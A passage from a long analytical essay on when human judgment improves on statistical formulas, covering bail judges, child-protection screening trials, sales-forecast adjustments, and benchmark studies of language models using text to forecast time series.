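The models of the two groups performed almost equally well. The stronger judges did better than their model, which suggests that they used private information to choose whom to release. The weaker judges did worse than theirs, so they would have done better by following their own habits more consistently. In the studies that Dawes and colleagues described, the part of people's judgments that a weighted sum could not reproduce was unrelated to accuracy. Among these judges, the part that their models could not reproduce helped the stronger group and harmed the weaker one, which an average across all judges would not show.

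This is some of the best evidence that people can improve on a formula by using what it leaves out, but it is indirect. Angelova and colleagues sorted the judges by the same misconduct rates they then tried to explain, so luck may account for some of the stronger group's lead. They also did not identify the facts that gave the stronger judges their advantage over the model. That advantage barely changed when they added private information from the reports to the model, such as homelessness, a missing telephone number and the pretrial officer's concerns. The judges may have relied on details the researchers did not code, such as the exact description of the charge.

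The stronger judges may also have prevented misconduct instead of predicting it. They were 13 points more likely than the weaker judges to require supervision before trial and 9 points more likely to impose conditions concerning drugs or alcohol, such as treatment. If these measures prevented misconduct, the stronger judges would have lower misconduct rates even if they were no better at choosing whom to release. As with the probation officers, it is hard to separate the accuracy of the judges' predictions from the effects of their actions.

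### What misled the weaker judges

The weaker judges put more weight than the stronger ones on some facts that did little to predict misconduct. They were 9 percentage points less likely to release a defendant with an out-of-state address than an otherwise similar one, while the stronger judges were 3 points less likely. For defendants with no telephone number, the gap was 10 points for the weaker judges and 6 for the stronger ones. The weaker judges also put too little weight on a charge of violence against an adult, which did predict misconduct. Such a charge lowered the chance of release by 2 points before a weaker judge and 4 points before a stronger one.

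These differences explain little of the weaker group's poor results. Adding the coded private information to the model of their decisions raised the estimated misconduct rate by only about 0.2 points, out of a total gap of 3.5 points.

Requiring bail money may have been another source of error. The weaker judges were 10 points more likely to require it, although the report contains no information about a defendant's finances. A judge who sets an amount without knowing what the defendant can pay may jail a low-risk person who is poor and release a high-risk person who has the money.

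Angelova and colleagues also examined how judges reacted after hearing the case of someone arrested for a homicide or another very serious violent crime while on pretrial release. Usually a different judge had released that person, and judges could learn almost nothing from the case about the next defendants. Yet over the following four shifts, their release rates fell by an average of 5.4 points before returning to normal.

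The weaker judges' release rate fell by 5.6 points, while the stronger judges' rate did not fall. The graph in NBER's *Algorithms, Judicial Discretion, and Pretrial Decisions* (2024) shows the weaker judges' rate down by about 12 points at its lowest, two shifts after the case. The difference between the two groups of judges is just short of statistical significance. Release rates fell by 10 points for non-white defendants and hardly at all for white defendants.

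Most of the additional detentions were of people the formula recommended releasing. If the judges had become better at spotting danger, misconduct among the people they still released should have fallen, but it stayed almost the same. That estimate could be off by about five points in either direction, so some benefit is possible. The simplest explanation is that a shocking case made judges see exceptions where there were none for a few shifts.

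In a survey, 28 of the judges rated the importance of 19 factors in deciding whether to require bail money. The stronger and weaker judges gave similar weight to the facts in the formula. The stronger judges put more weight on other personal facts, especially mental health, substance abuse and financial resources, while the weaker judges put more weight on race. With so few judges, both differences are about as large as the margin of error. The survey also asked about bail money, so the answers are not direct evidence of why judges overrode the formula.

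### Objections to the bail study

One objection is that the method extends a line to a point that few judges reach. The risk is smaller at low scores, because at least one judge usually released everyone below the cut-off. But the result depends heavily on the line. If the researchers had not used random assignment, and had assumed that the detained defendants could be anything from entirely safe to certain to commit misconduct, the share of judges doing worse than the formula could have been anywhere from 0% to 98%.

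A second objection is that judges may have aims other than preventing misconduct in general. A judge who worries only about violence might accept more missed court dates and so look less skilled than she is. Angelova and colleagues repeated the analysis with different lines, kinds of misconduct and groups of defendants.

| Version of the analysis | Judges worse than the formula | Judges worse than random release |
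|---|---|---|
| Main analysis | 90% | 69% |
| Line allowed to curve | 98% | 92% |
| No adjustment for time and shift | 97% | 41% |
| Missed court dates only | 76% | 20% |
| New arrests only | 89% | 84% |
| New arrests for violence only | 94% | 92% |
| Misconduct weighted by its cost to society | 91% | 80% |
| Defendants charged with felonies | 78% | 14% |
| Other defendants | 81% | 80% |

The researchers also extended each line only as far as the most lenient judge and made best-case and worst-case assumptions about the remaining defendants. Under those assumptions, between 87% and 90% of judges did worse than the formula. Most judges therefore did worse than the formula in every check, including the one that counts only violence. The checks don't consistently support the claim that most judges did worse than random release, since that share ranges from 14% to 92%.

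Judges might also accept more misconduct to treat white and non-white defendants more equally. About a third of them produced a smaller racial gap than the formula among defendants with the same risk of misconduct. But the judges with smaller gaps were more likely to be in the stronger group, so a concern for fairness does not explain the weaker judges' results. The researchers found similar results for defendants of different ages and levels of education. They did not divide defendants by employment or parenthood, which some judges may care about even though the law does not allow them to consider either for its own sake.

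Judges seem to respond to more than their own estimate of the risk. In *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High*, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2024) found that judges facing re-election were much more likely just before the vote to follow recommendations to detain, with little change in misconduct. In Albright's *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, recommendations of leniency increased lenient bail decisions by 30% to 40% in marginal cases. Albright thinks a recommendation may change the consequences of a decision for the judge. For example, a judge may expect less blame for a release that the formula supported. If so, some decisions to override or follow the formula reveal little about what the judge believed.

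### Hiring managers and doctors

Employers also face unobserved outcomes, because they never learn how the applicants they rejected would have done in the job. In *Discretion in Hiring* (2018), Hoffman, Kahn and Li studied 15 firms that introduced a test for applicants to low-skilled service jobs, and measured how long the people hired stayed (Chicago Policy Review, *Testing vs. Discretion*). Among managers with similar pools of applicants, those who appeared to overrule the test more often made hires who left sooner on average. We would expect the opposite if managers overruled the test mainly because they knew something important about an applicant. Hoffman and colleagues conclude that managers often overrule it because they are biased or mistaken, but they do not claim that managers never have useful private information. Length of employment also misses some possible benefits of overruling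 the test, since a manager might prefer someone who will work well for six months to someone who will work badly for two years.

Doctors face a similar choice when a treatment guideline does not seem to suit a patient. *Fixing Misallocation with Guidelines* (Abaluck and colleagues, 2021) studied the treatment of atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat that increases the risk of stroke. According to Angelova and colleagues' summary, measurable differences in how much patients would benefit did not justify most departures from the guidelines, and many doctors' decisions were no better than random. However, a doctor may know something about a patient that is not in the data. Angelova and colleagues also cite a 2022 study by Finkelstein and others, which found that doctors and their close relatives follow medication guidelines less often than other patients do. They may have expertise that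 justifies the exceptions, but the lower rate alone does not show that the exceptions made them healthier.

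## Where human knowledge improved on the formula

About a tenth of the bail judges did better than their formula, apparently because they made good use of private information. There is also evidence from child protection and sales forecasting that people can improve on a formula. In both fields, people routinely know something important that the formula leaves out, such as what a caller has just said about a child, or that a big promotion starts next month.

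### A trial in child protection

*Better Together?* (Grimon and Mills, 2026) reports a randomized trial in one of Colorado's largest counties. Teams of about five social workers there discuss new reports of child abuse or neglect each weekday morning and send an investigator to about 30% of the families. The trial ran from November 2020 to March 2022 and covered 4,681 children named in 2,832 reports. The teams could look up a risk score for each child in a random half of the households, but not in the rest.

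The score ran from 1 to 20 and estimated the chance that the authorities would place the child in foster care within two years. That chance was under 0.5% for a score of 1, 14% for a score of 15 and 48% for a score of 20. The formula had an AUC of 0.76. It used several hundred facts, but most of its predictive power came from the household's past contact with child protection services. It did not use the new report that the team was meeting to discuss, because the text of new reports never reached the state servers where the formula ran.

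The teams therefore always had information that the formula lacked. They heard the whole report read aloud before they looked at the score, and they could also look up nearly all of the records behind the score. In one case, the team noted that the home had guns, possibly loaded, and that someone had threatened to kill another person and reached for a gun. In another, a caregiver had crashed a car while drunk, with an unrestrained child inside. The teams investigated both families.

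State law also limited how far a team could follow the score. It required an investigation of any clear allegation of sexual abuse, even if the family had no record. A family with a long record and a high score did not qualify for an investigation if the new report described nothing that the law counts as abuse or neglect.

Grimon and Mills measured harm using statewide hospital records, starting 30 days after each child entered the trial. The table shows the average number of visits per child for the six kinds of visit they chose in advance. The p-value is the chance of a difference at least this large if access to the score had no effect.

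| Type of hospital visit | Average per child without the score | Change with the score | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| High-priority admission | 0.543 | −13% | .112 |
| Injury | 0.166 | −21% | .068 |
| Avoidable emergency visit | 0.137 | −12% | .335 |
| Exposure to drugs or alcohol | 0.079 | −44% | .063 |
| Assault or self-harm | 0.015 | −34% | .142 |
| Diagnosed maltreatment | 0.012 | −16% | .585 |

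All six measures of harm fell, but none of the changes was statistically significant on its own at the usual .05 level. Injury admissions fell by an estimated 21%, with a range from a fall of about 43% to a rise of about 2%. The estimate in an earlier version of the paper was 29%. When Grimon and Mills averaged the six measures into an index, it was 0.05 standard deviations lower for children whose teams could see the score (p = .046). They had not decided in advance how to combine the measures, but most of the other methods they tried gave similar results.

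The trial gives fairly good evidence that a formula can help people make better decisions. To support the broken-leg argument, we also need evidence that people can improve on the formula. That depends on how the teams used the score and how they would have compared with the score alone.

### What the teams did with the score

The teams investigated about as many families when they had the score as when they didn't. In both groups, high-scoring children were hardly more likely than low-scoring ones to have their families investigated, so the teams with the score were not simply following it.

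So the teams departed from the score very often. If a rule based only on the score selected the 30% of children with the highest scores for investigation, and the teams chose their 30% without regard to the score, both would select 9% of children and neither would select 49%. They would differ on the other 42%, which is too many disagreements for rare facts to explain.

Yet the teams with the score chose better. Later harm among the children they decided not to investigate was 0.06 standard deviations lower than among those left alone by teams without the score. Chance had made the two groups of families alike at the start, so the difference suggests that the teams had become better at recognising which children were safe, although it just misses statistical significance at the .05 level. Investigators also found injuries on about 11% of the children they visited when the team had the score,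 compared with 6% when it did not. The investigators did not normally see the score, so it probably didn't make them look harder.

When the teams had the score, the share of their notes that mentioned siblings or custody rose by 4.1 percentage points from 59.2%, and the share that included words about time, such as "new", "prior" and "immediate", rose by 4.3 points from 65.1%. Grimon and Mills suggest that, with the score, the teams had less work to do piecing together a family's history, so they could concentrate on what had changed and what the new report meant in light of that history.

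The word counts only weakly support this explanation. The list of time words includes terms for a family's past as well as recent events and urgency, so the rise doesn't show that teams talked more about recent changes. Grimon and Mills also can't rule out that any number on the screen would have prompted a more careful discussion.

The benefit appeared mainly in complicated cases. The notes contained a sign of uncertainty, such as a question mark or the word "unclear", in about half of the cases. The index of harm fell by about 0.10 standard deviations in those cases and did not change in the others. If the teams had mainly been catching obvious exceptions, the benefit might have appeared where they were sure instead.

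Studies of similar scores have found smaller effects. In *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?*, Eiermann, Fitzpatrick and colleagues (2026) analysed transcripts of team discussions about 207 reports in Douglas County, Colorado. Teams with access to the score paid attention to it when it was very high or very low and tended to disregard it in between. When the score conflicted with their own view, they said it relied too heavily on old records and lacked context. Eiermann and colleagues found only two cases in which a high score changed a team's decision.

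*Predictive Algorithms in the Frontlines of the Administrative State* (Haim and Vaithianathan, 2026) studied a western US county whose computer system could display the score in morning meetings but not in afternoon ones. Vaithianathan also led the team that developed the score in Grimon and Mills's trial. In this county, access to the score led teams to investigate fewer low-risk families but had no such effect for higher-risk families, and its influence faded over time. Neither study shows that the Colorado result is wrong, since a score might change what people discuss without anyone saying it changed their mind. But both make a large effect on children's injuries somewhat harder to believe.

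### Whether the score would have done as well alone

The law did not allow the score alone to decide cases, so the trial could not test that directly. Grimon and Mills instead estimated what would have happened if the county had investigated the 30% of children with the highest scores. They took the children whose teams had no score and grouped them by what the team did and what this rule would have done. The shares in the table assume, as before, that the teams' choices were unrelated to the score.

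| | Rule would investigate | Rule would not investigate |
|---|---|---|
| Team investigated | Actual outcome known (9%) | Assume the child would have been no worse off without an investigation (21%) |
| Team did not investigate | Assume an investigation would have reduced harm by a fixed amount (21%) | Actual outcome known (49%) |

Nobody knows how much an investigation reduces harm, so Grimon and Mills tried a range of values. They never let a child's estimated harm fall below that of a child with no relevant hospital visits. For reductions smaller than one standard deviation, the range they consider realistic, teams with the score did better than the rule, but the differences were small enough to be due to chance. For larger reductions, the two were about equal. In their abstract, Grimon and Mills claim that people and the score together "would outperform" the score alone, which is a stronger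 claim than this estimate supports.

A rough calculation shows why the rule gains so little. About 59% of children in the group without the score had no hospital visits, so an investigation could not have reduced their measured harm. If the same is true of the 21% of children whom only the rule would investigate, at most 41% of them could benefit. If investigation reduced harm by 0.5 standard deviations for those who could benefit, average harm would fall by at most .21 × .41 × .5, or about 0.04 standard deviations, compared with the 0.05 that teams with the score achieved.

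The assumption that every investigation only the team wanted was useless clearly favours the rule, since some of those investigations probably protected a child. It guarantees that the rule does at least as well as teams without the score. Teams with the score still did about as well as the rule, which counts in their favour.

The assumption of a fixed reduction is less favorable to the rule. Suppose only the rule would investigate ten particular children. Nine would have no hospital visits, and one would have a harm index 10 standard deviations above the minimum. If an investigation reduces a child's harm by at most 0.5 standard deviations, investigating all ten reduces total harm by 0.5. If it halves a child's harm, the total reduction is 5. This possibility matters because the worst-affected 1% of children in the trial were 2.6 to 29 standard deviations above the mean. If investigations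 do most for the children in the greatest danger, the estimate understates the rule's benefit.

The rule was also unusually easy to beat because it used no information from the new report. A formula that included even the type of allegation might have done considerably better. Someone could test this, since Grimon and Mills obtained the allegation types in coded form from the county. The estimate compares people who had information from the new report with a formula that didn't, so it is of little use for judging how they would compare if both had it.

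### Knowing whom an investigation would help

A child at high risk may have little to gain from another investigation. In the trial, 30% of children with the highest score had already been investigated in the previous year. Suppose an investigation would lower one child's risk of serious harm from 40% to 38%, and another's from 15% to 5%. A county with time for only one investigation should choose the second child, although a formula that ranks children by risk would rank the first child higher.

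Grimon and Mills suspect that the teams took this into account. If they did, many of their departures from the score rejected its recommendation but accepted the estimate behind it, as with the doctor whose patient lives hours from a hospital. A team could accept that a child had a 48% chance of entering foster care and still see no reason to send an investigator who had visited the month before.

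Another result fits this explanation. Some counties require an investigation, or a supervisor's permission to skip one, when a child's score is very high. Grimon and Mills asked whether such a requirement would have helped. Among children with a score of 20 whom the teams did not investigate, later harm was almost 0.6 standard deviations above average when the teams had no score, but only 0.1 above when they had it. Seeing the score seems to have helped teams pick out the high-scoring children who needed a visit, leaving much less for a fixed requirement to improve. The estimate is imprecise because few children had a score of 20.

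The teams may also have cared about who bears the burden of investigations. Grimon and Mills estimate that if the teams had followed the rule, they would have investigated more Hispanic and low-income families, with no sign of a greater reduction in harm among those children. Comparing only the predictions would give the teams no credit for avoiding this.

### When the displayed score was wrong

In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, a computer fault created a natural experiment on whether people notice a formula's mistakes. Since August 2016, staff on the county's child protection hotline have seen a score from 1 to 20 when they decide whether to investigate a call. The score combines the chance of another report with the chance that the authorities will remove the child from home. If the score for removal is 18 or more, the screen shows a flag, and the worker needs a supervisor's approval to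 skip the investigation.

After the score came into use, the county discovered that its database had been sending the formula zeros in place of some facts about families. As a result, many displayed scores were too low or too high, though usually only slightly. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, compared the scores workers saw with scores recalculated from the corrected data.

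Workers' decisions matched the correct scores better than the displayed ones. Among cases with a displayed score of 11 to 15, workers chose to investigate almost 60% of those whose correct score was higher, compared with about 30% of the others. They investigated 66% of all cases flagged on the screen, but 57% of those flagged by mistake.

The extra investigations seem to have been worthwhile. Among investigated cases with a displayed score of 11 to 15, the county offered services to more than half of the families whose score was too low, and to 15% of the others.

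The workers had much more information than the score. They had spoken to the caller, and they had access to the county's records, which were still correct. Many had learned the job before the score existed, so they knew how to read those records for themselves. The screen did not show the data used to calculate the score, and De-Arteaga and colleagues think workers might have discovered the fault if it had.

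So workers could have corrected for the error without noticing it. Suppose a mother has six earlier reports, but the formula receives a zero for that count and gives her child a score of 12 instead of 17. A worker who reads about the six reports and decides to investigate will make the right decision even if she never looks at the score. When we later group cases by displayed score, she will appear to have spotted the error. De-Arteaga and colleagues show that the score did influence workers, since their decisions changed when the county introduced it. But the gap between 60% and 30% measures how much they relied on other information, not how often they noticed a faulty score.

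In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, a longer version of the study, Fogliato, De-Arteaga and Chouldechova compared cases with the same correct score, controlling for the type of allegation, the worker and the month. The odds that workers would investigate were about 70% higher when the displayed score was too low. If workers had only been correcting for the error, the odds should have been the same. The likely reason for the difference is that the error did not affect families at random. The families whose scores it lowered may have been at greater risk than even their correct scores indicated, and the county was also more likely to offer them services after an investigation.

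The recalculated scores may be misleading too. Some differed from the displayed scores because the records had changed since the call, for example when the county identified a different adult as the person responsible for the harm. An investigation could lead to such a change, so in some cases the displayed score may seem too low only because a worker chose to investigate. The researchers expect these changes to have affected the scores less than the missing data did.

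Workers were less successful when the screen wrongly showed a flag. In the 41 such cases in the longer study, workers were more likely to investigate than in similar cases, and their investigations were less likely to lead to services. Because there were so few cases, Fogliato and colleagues treat this only as a hint that a flag may lead people to act on a mistaken score. The earlier figures of 57% and 66% don't contradict this, because workers could follow false flags less often than correct ones and still follow them too often.

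The Allegheny result is good evidence for letting people override a formula, but it does not show that they can beat one that works properly. The workers protected families from the effects of a computer fault, and the study's main standard for a good decision was the score the formula would have given with the right data.

### Adjusting sales forecasts

Sales forecasts are easier to check than decisions about children, because a company eventually learns how much it sold. At many companies, planners adjust a computer's forecast to allow for events they know about. Robert Fildes, Paul Goodwin, Michael Lawrence and Konstantinos Nikolopoulos examined this practice in *Effective forecasting and judgmental adjustments* (2009), using more than 60,000 forecasts and outcomes from four supply-chain companies.

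In three of the four companies, the planners' adjustments made forecasts more accurate on average. Larger adjustments tended to help most, while smaller ones often made forecasts worse. Downward adjustments were much more likely to improve a forecast than upward ones, which more often went in the wrong direction. Fildes and colleagues attributed this to a general bias towards optimism.

The size of an adjustment is a rough guide to the reason for it. A planner who cuts a forecast by half probably knows of a specific event, such as the loss of a big customer. A planner who raises it by 3% may only have a feeling about the market, or may be giving extra weight to recent sales that the forecast already reflects.

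A few large successes can hide many small failures. Suppose that a computer's forecasts are right on average, and a planner moves them up or down by 5 units for no good reason. Each change adds an average of 25 to the squared error. He then learns of a promotion that will add 60 units to sales, and raises the forecast by 50. If the computer's forecast was otherwise correct, the squared error falls from 3,600 to 100, which is enough to offset 140 of the pointless changes. His adjustments could therefore reduce the average squared error even if more than 99% of them made the forecast worse.

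A company in this position could keep most of the benefit by discouraging adjustments below a certain size. That threshold would have to vary by product, since 50 units may be a large change for one and trivial for another. Planners might also exaggerate their adjustments to exceed it. Asking planners to name the specific event behind each change would be a more direct test, and the company could check later whether the event took place.

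Federal probation officers showed a similar difference between upward and downward adjustments. Their many upward overrides were poor, while their few downward ones looked better. The motives were presumably different, since officers worry about missing a dangerous person and planners may hope for good sales. But both groups did worse when they adjusted in the direction they had a reason to favor.

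Research on pricing and stock control is also mixed. In a field experiment that Kesavan and Kushwaha published in 2020, merchants in the automotive industry could override a data-driven tool. The researchers concluded that companies should reconsider the value of letting managers do this. But according to a review by Fogliato and colleagues, the effect of overrides differed between groups of decisions, so the overall average could hide some useful ones.

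The same review describes cases where people improve on a formula. Karlinsky-Shichor and Netzer found that human judgment could raise profits when a business customer wanted a quote for an order with unique or complex features. Van Donselaar and colleagues found that store managers improved on an automatic ordering system by considering the cost of handling goods in the shop. A manager who orders early to spread out the work of filling shelves is pursuing an aim that the system's designers left out, not disputing the sales forecast.

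Companies could also tell planners which facts the computer has already used. Doing this improved forecasts in Balakrishnan and colleagues' online experiments, though a real planner may find it harder than their participants did to separate those facts from what only she knows.

### Rare facts or knowledge of the whole case

Only some of these gains came from anything like a broken leg. The large adjustments to sales forecasts probably come closest, since many of them must reflect a specific event with an obvious effect. But events such as promotions are common, and a company that records them could add them to its formula. A fire at the only factory is a better example, because nobody could have included it in advance.

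The errors in Allegheny County also resemble broken legs in some ways. Anyone could check whether a family had earlier reports, and recognizing that a score based on zeros was unreliable required no doubtful theory. But the missing facts were ordinary ones that the formula was designed to use, so the lasting remedy was to repair the database. Human judgment was most valuable before anyone knew the database needed repair.

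In the Colorado trial, the teams' advantage came mostly from knowledge of the whole case. A single fact, such as a loaded gun within reach of someone making threats, may be decisive. But the teams had a new report to consider for every family, and they departed from the score far too often for each departure to rest on a rare fact. The trial therefore supports a different argument for human judgment, that when a formula omits much of the relevant information in most cases, people should make the decision. That argument weakens as formulas include more of the case file. The broken-leg exception would remain, because an event like the broken leg of Meehl's professor can happen after the file is complete.

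This may help explain why the Colorado teams did well and the probation officers did not. The officers often cited things their formula already measured, whereas the Colorado teams knew that the score summarized a family's past and that their job was to judge the new report. At the end of the trial, supervisors could still correctly describe what the score covered.

Grimon and Mills also suggest that restricting a formula's inputs may help, because it leaves people with a clear role. The trial can't support that advice, since no team used a score that included the new report. Leaving out useful facts makes a formula less accurate, which would be worthwhile only if people used those facts better than the formula would have. A county could tell its staff exactly what a fuller score contains and test whether they do better with it than with the restricted one.

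Other differences may also matter. The Colorado teams discussed each family until everyone agreed, while most bail judges decided alone and in minutes. Grimon and Mills compared larger and smaller teams but could not establish that size affected the reduction in harm. Researchers also used different measures of success. They judged the probation officers by how well their risk levels predicted arrests, and the Colorado teams by what happened to the children after their decisions. A team could have done well on the second measure while predicting harm no better than the score, if it was better at choosing the families that an investigation would help.

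## Whether language models can find and use the decisive fact

In the Colorado trial, the formula could not use the new report about a family because the text never reached the servers that ran the formula. A language model, an AI system trained on large amounts of text, can read documents and answer questions about them, so it could have read the same report as the team.

That would remove two of the three reasons why formulas leave facts out. A fact that appears only in notes would no longer need its own variable. Rarity would matter less too, because a language model can draw on general knowledge, as Meehl's sociologist did. It has learned from many descriptions of injuries and what they prevent people from doing, so it may not need past cases of professors in hip casts. The model still can't use a fact that nobody wrote down.

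A language model that can read a file will not necessarily make a better prediction. Like a person, it has to find the decisive fact, recognise that it is decisive and change the prediction by the right amount.

The closest direct tests come from forecasting. Researchers give a model the past values of something, such as electricity demand, together with text about events that may affect it. They then remove the text and measure how much worse the forecast becomes. They can also compare the model's forecasts with those of a formula that uses only the numbers. Researchers also see every outcome, whereas a bail court never learns what detained defendants would have done if released.

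### When the text is certain to matter

Context is Key is a benchmark, or standard set of test problems, with 71 forecasting tasks that researchers designed by hand. Each task includes a text that is needed for an accurate forecast. In one task, the past values drop to zero during periods of maintenance. The text explains this, so a good forecaster ignores the zeros and continues the earlier trend and seasonal pattern. A formula might treat the zeros as ordinary data, much as the Allegheny County formula did when a database fault sent it zeros.

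In *Beyond Naïve Prompting*, Ashok, Williams and colleagues (2025) gave these tasks to language models with and without the text. Their error score, where lower is better, compares a range of possible forecasts with the actual values, gives priority to the period the text should affect, and penalises forecasts that break limits stated in the text.

| Forecaster | Error without the text | Error with the text |
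|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.509 | 0.114 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.504 | 0.271 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.457 | 0.108 |
| Chronos Large, a formula | 0.492 | Cannot read text |

Without the text, the language models forecast about as well as the formula. Adding the text cut errors by more than three-quarters for Claude and Gemini and by almost half for GPT-5.2.

The newer models needed little help from past cases. When Ashok and colleagues added one solved example of the same kind of task, Claude Sonnet 4.5 did not improve, and GPT-5.2 and Gemini 2.5 Pro improved by only 4% to 7%, while the older GPT-4o improved by 48%. The newer models could apparently work out what most of the texts implied without an example, as the sociologist worked out what the broken leg implied.

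A model can work out what a text implies without using it in its forecast. In a further test, Ashok and colleagues asked each model to explain how the text should affect the forecast before forecasting. They wrote a correct explanation for every task, and five people checked each one. Three language models then judged whether the tested models' explanations contained the key points, and they agreed with human judges on more than 90% of a sample.

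The two best models, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.2, explained the effect correctly and improved their forecast in 75% of tasks. In other tasks, models explained the effect correctly but did not improve the forecast enough, which Ashok and colleagues call the "Execution Gap". A model might write that sales will stop when a factory closes and then forecast only a modest fall. Larger models gave far fewer wrong explanations than small ones, but the gap between explanation and forecast remained.

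The apparent size of the gap depends on what counts as an improvement. To pass the main test, a model had to use the text to at least halve its error in the part of the forecast the text should affect, so a 40% reduction would have failed. The pattern was similar with thresholds from 30% to 80%.

Ashok and colleagues also tried giving language models a formula's forecast to correct, which resembles an override. They tested six versions, combining three formulas with two ways of making the correction. The best version reduced GPT-5.2's error from 0.271 to 0.167. But Claude Sonnet 4.5 did worse in five of the six versions than when it forecast from scratch. It may have stayed too close to the formula's numbers.

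Context is Key, by design, includes no ordinary cases with irrelevant notes, so a model that changes its forecast whenever it is given a text will do well. The results therefore show that language models can often use a decisive fact once they are given it, but they don't measure how often the models would mistake an ordinary case for an exception.

### When the text is ordinary news

*LEAF* (Tan, Parmar and colleagues, 2026) used news whose importance nobody had arranged in advance. An AI search system collected reports relevant to the weather, electricity demand, commodity prices, share prices and political events. Two other AI systems checked each report's truth and date, and the researchers kept it only if both agreed. They wanted to test models on periods after their training ended, using only news available at the time of the forecast.

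In one set of tasks, models chose which of three ways a value would move. The table gives the accuracy of Claude Opus 5, one of the newest models in the study.

| Prediction | Past values only | Past values and news |
|---|---|---|
| Weather, 3 days ahead | 45.9% | 69.3% |
| Weather, 7 days ahead | 59.4% | 69.2% |
| Electricity demand, 3 days ahead | 50.6% | 64.7% |
| Electricity demand, 7 days ahead | 68.9% | 77.4% |
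| Shares in large companies, 1 day ahead | 39.7% | 38.9% |
| Shares in large companies, 2 days ahead | 44.0% | 45.7% |
| Shares in mid-sized companies, 3 months ahead | 41.5% | 42.3% |
| Shares in mid-sized companies, 6 months ahead | 54.7% | 59.8% |

The news helped most with weather and electricity. Share prices tend to reflect public news quickly, so a report that is important to a company may be of little use for predicting where its share price will go next. Among the five commercial models in the main comparison, accuracy rose in 38 of 40 tests. Both falls were smaller than one percentage point, and one amounts to a single forecast out of 164. The paper is therefore nearly right to describe the benefit for commercial models as consistent across all settings.

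When forecasting exact hourly values, most language models did no better than good formulas, even with the news. Claude Opus 5 was the exception. For electricity three days ahead, its average error fell from 0.484 without the news to 0.423 with it, while the better of two formulas had an average error of 0.474. For the weather, its error fell from 0.808 to 0.639, compared with 0.693 for the formula.

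The large gains for weather may have come from repeating meteorologists' forecasts. News published before a storm often includes such a forecast, and the search system may have collected these reports for the language model. Repeating a forecast would still be useful, but it would be weaker evidence that the model can reason from a rare fact to its effect.

Tan and colleagues also asked 47 specialists to check 500 of the collected events. The search system, which ran on Gemini 3.1 Pro, had labelled each event as good or bad for the value in question and explained how the event would affect that value. The specialists agreed with almost 90% of the labels but only 17.3% of the explanations. The explanations often relied on links that the system had no evidence for, such as one between the worldwide expansion of chip-wafer production and the price of a particular type of computer memory.

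These explanations cannot have affected the results, because Tan and colleagues did not show them to the models that made the forecasts. But they show the risk of accepting an override because a language model has given a good reason for it. Meehl's fourth condition was that the prediction must not rest on a doubtful theory, and a language model can produce a doubtful theory as readily as Jones's clinician.

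### An event whose effect has ended

A model can read about a real event, correctly identify that it affected the past, and still be wrong about the future. Liu, Yang and colleagues (2026) describe such a case in *World2TS*. They built a large collection of numerical series linked to events that may have affected them, using an AI agent to search and people to review the results. They then tested three systems, GPT-5.6, DeepSeek-V4-Flash and a forecasting agent called CastFSR-Zero, on six series, one each from electricity, transport, weather, health, finance and cryptocurrency.

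Text reduced the error in 49 of 54 comparisons, but these apply three error measures to the same 18 pairs of forecasts, so they are not 54 independent tests. Text reduced the average size of the error, the simplest of the three measures, in 16 of the 18 pairs. It reduced GPT-5.6's average error for electricity demand by 17.8%. For electricity and transport, however, a formula trained on each series did better than every system with text.

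In the most successful example, the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention had switched from daily to weekly reporting, so the recorded numbers fell to almost zero on most days and jumped every Friday. Without the text, the model's interpretation of the near-zero values was uncertain, and its forecast smoothed away the next Friday's peak. Adding the text led the model to identify the weekly pattern and continue it, and its error fell by 96.7%.

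In the other example, a storm had caused power cuts and reduced electricity demand. The forecast made from numbers alone followed recent demand and its daily cycle. When the model was also given the text, it predicted that the power cuts would keep demand low, and its error rose by 93.1%. It correctly identified the event and its effect, but overestimated how long the effect would last. The sociologist would make the same mistake if he kept predicting that Professor X would stay at home after the leg had healed.

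This went against the models' instructions, which were to treat past events mainly as explanations for changes already visible in the numbers, and to alter a forecast only if those numbers suggested the effect would continue. Liu and colleagues do not name the model that made either forecast. They also chose the two cases as illustrations, so the 93.1% is an example of how bad a mistake can be and does not measure how often such mistakes happen.

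Two features of the test probably make text look more useful than it would be in everyday forecasting. First, Liu and colleagues used only periods with at least one linked event in the recent past, which left out uneventful periods, when changing the forecast could only do harm. Second, the version with text also included what the numbers measured. If the text identifies them as American COVID-19 figures from 2022, a model may reproduce some of them from its training data. Tan and colleagues found that this kind of memorization can matter a great deal. The models they tested predicted the direction of share prices far better for 2023 and early 2024, before the models' training ended, than for later periods.

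### Irrelevant text and needless changes

Chen, Zhuang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Numerical Time Series*, tested a broader range of ordinary text. Their 14 datasets include news, holidays and promotions, but many dates have no text. They scored each error relative to that of a simple method that repeats the previous season's values, so the simple method scores 1.

The researchers first tested four forecasting models that combine numbers with text and were trained on each dataset. Adding the text reduced the error of all four, but only by 1% to 10%. The researchers then replaced each piece of text with an irrelevant one or moved it to the wrong date. Three of the four models lost more than four-fifths of the improvement, and one of those did slightly worse than with no text.

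The best forecaster overall was Chronos-2, a formula that used no text. It scored 0.73 (lower is better), while the best of the four models with text scored 0.91. A county or company that replaced a strong formula with a weaker model that can use text might therefore lose more accuracy than it gained.

Someone could instead keep the strong formula and let a language model adjust its forecasts, as planners do with sales forecasts. Chen and colleagues had the open model Qwen3.6 revise Chronos-2's forecasts using the available text. In the four datasets they present as examples, the revisions reduced the error by 6% for American shares, made almost no difference for a series on public security, and increased the error by 10% for transport and 12% for retail sales. Chen and colleagues suggest that the model made unnecessary changes to forecasts that were already accurate, as human planners often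 do with small adjustments.

Qwen3.6 is much weaker at forecasting than the best models in the other studies. When it forecast by itself, its error was more than eight times the error from repeating the previous season. We therefore can't infer from this result how GPT-5.6 or Claude Opus 5 would revise the same forecasts. The result does show that access to text can make a good formula's forecasts worse, which Context is Key could not show.

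One remedy is to vary the language model's weight from case to case. In *TSFM Meets LLM*, Ram, Narasimhan and colleagues (2026) have a language model forecast several times from the same numbers and text, and measure how much its answers differ. A formula then takes the typical answer and this spread as inputs, and learns to rely more on the language model when its answers are close together. They report errors up to 12% lower than those of leading formulas and language models such as GPT-4o.

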